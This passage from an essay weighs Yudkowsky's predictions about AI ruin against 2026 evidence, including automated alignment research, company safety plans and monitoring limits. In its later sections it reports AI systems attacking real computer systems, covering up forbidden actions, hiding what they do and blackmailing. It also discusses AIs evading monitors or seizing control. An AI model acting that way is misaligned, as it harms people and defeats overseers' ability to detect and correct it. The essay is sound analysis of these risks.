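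The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score it closed. For example, raising a score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap. The best methods substantially reduced all ten failures while mostly preserving the models' general abilities. They also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to find bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

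Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. Starting the agents from the humans' ideas didn't help. People with several months might have done better, but the experiment shows that work on these failures can now move much faster than in 2022.

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public tests could show whether a method worked without relying on human judgment. Their choice fits Yudkowsky's complaint that researchers choose problems on which they can show success. It was also sensible, because an AI's mistakes could go unnoticed on a problem where human judgment is poor. Anthropic acknowledged in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging", even though researchers can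 measure many common failures.

Researchers can therefore recognize progress on failures they already know how to measure, but the experiment doesn't show whether they can do so on harder problems. Agreement among researchers wouldn't settle this, because Yudkowsky thought most of them were wrong about which problems mattered. Somebody would need to check years later which proposals helped.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates experiments from conceptual research, which means deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. Current AI is clearly suited to running experiments. Yudkowsky's complaint now applies much more strongly to conceptual research, because faster experiments don't help much if people are measuring the wrong thing.

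Some researchers accept the good news but still share much of the worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned", and would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection over what a median human would want. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought values of this kind were far too complicated to teach on a first try. But evhub, who works at Anthropic, was still very worried about aligning future models.

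### Whether anyone has a plan

Yudkowsky wrote in point 42 that "there's no plan," meaning no written, public plan for survival. Several AI companies now publish safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 has required large developers to do so since January 2026. These frameworks meet his easiest requirement, that a plan be written and public.

Some of them contain definite commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks against its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public reward program combined. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic said it was moderately confident of succeeding. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October. The goal and deadline are public, but Anthropic judged the result itself.

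That goal was about stopping people from misusing an AI, and a framework can contain many such goals without explaining how to align a superintelligence. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic called aligning a superintelligence "still an unsolved problem". Anthropic can therefore have a research plan, but it can't yet have an alignment plan that is known to work.

A plan for survival also has to cover what happens if the research fails. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the third version of its scaling policy dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance that its models were safe. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic stays among the leading companies and shows that such companies can build AI responsibly, so that the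 others have to follow.

Mowshowitz thought this could be enough if alignment is difficult but solvable with Anthropic's methods. If it is much harder than that, he thought things looked grim for everyone. Yudkowsky firmly believes it is much harder, and would probably regard the missing commitment to stop as one of the "gaping holes" he wrote about. His claim that "there's no plan" is out of date, but no company has yet published a plan that would satisfy him.

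In 2025, MIRI published its own plan, a draft international agreement. The plan depends on governments adopting it rather than on solving alignment in time.

### Claims that nothing has yet tested

The most important claim in the June list, that failure on the "first critical try" kills everyone, remains untested. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues wrote that models were not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to pose catastrophic risks. The results compared here therefore all come from the period when, as Yudkowsky agreed, people could still learn from mistakes.

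One threshold he gave was an AI that could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Models have come closer to both abilities. Lindsey mentions incidents in which Claude and other AIs attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI development work, though with human supervision and on Anthropic's own computers. Doing the same work secretly on computers it had broken into would be much harder.

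The incidents were serious but not fatal, and people could investigate them afterwards, as critics such as Barnett and colleagues had expected with moderately capable AIs. But investigators can draw the wrong lesson. Anthropic first told the US Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude had hacked people were best understood as the result of a "misconfiguration", not misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter.

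Monitoring might give people more warning before an AI becomes dangerous, but nobody knows how well it would work against an AI that was trying to evade it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

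People might not notice if they passed the first critical try, because the release of an AI that could have killed everyone but behaved well might look like any other. Its good behavior could count against Yudkowsky's prediction only if someone showed that it had the ability and the opportunity to kill everyone.

Several other claims cannot be tested until AI reaches the same threshold. Yudkowsky estimated that five more developers would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, but no developer can do so yet. Nobody has used an AI to stop every other developer either, so his claim that no AI weak enough to be safe could do this rests on argument alone. So does his prediction that superintelligences would make deals with each other and leave humanity out.

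He also guessed that about half of superintelligence's alignment problems would first appear after AIs had begun to deceive their makers. Models already try to hide some of what they do. If that counts as the start of that deception, about half of the problems are still to come by his estimate. He expected some of them to appear only in an AI that was confident of winning.
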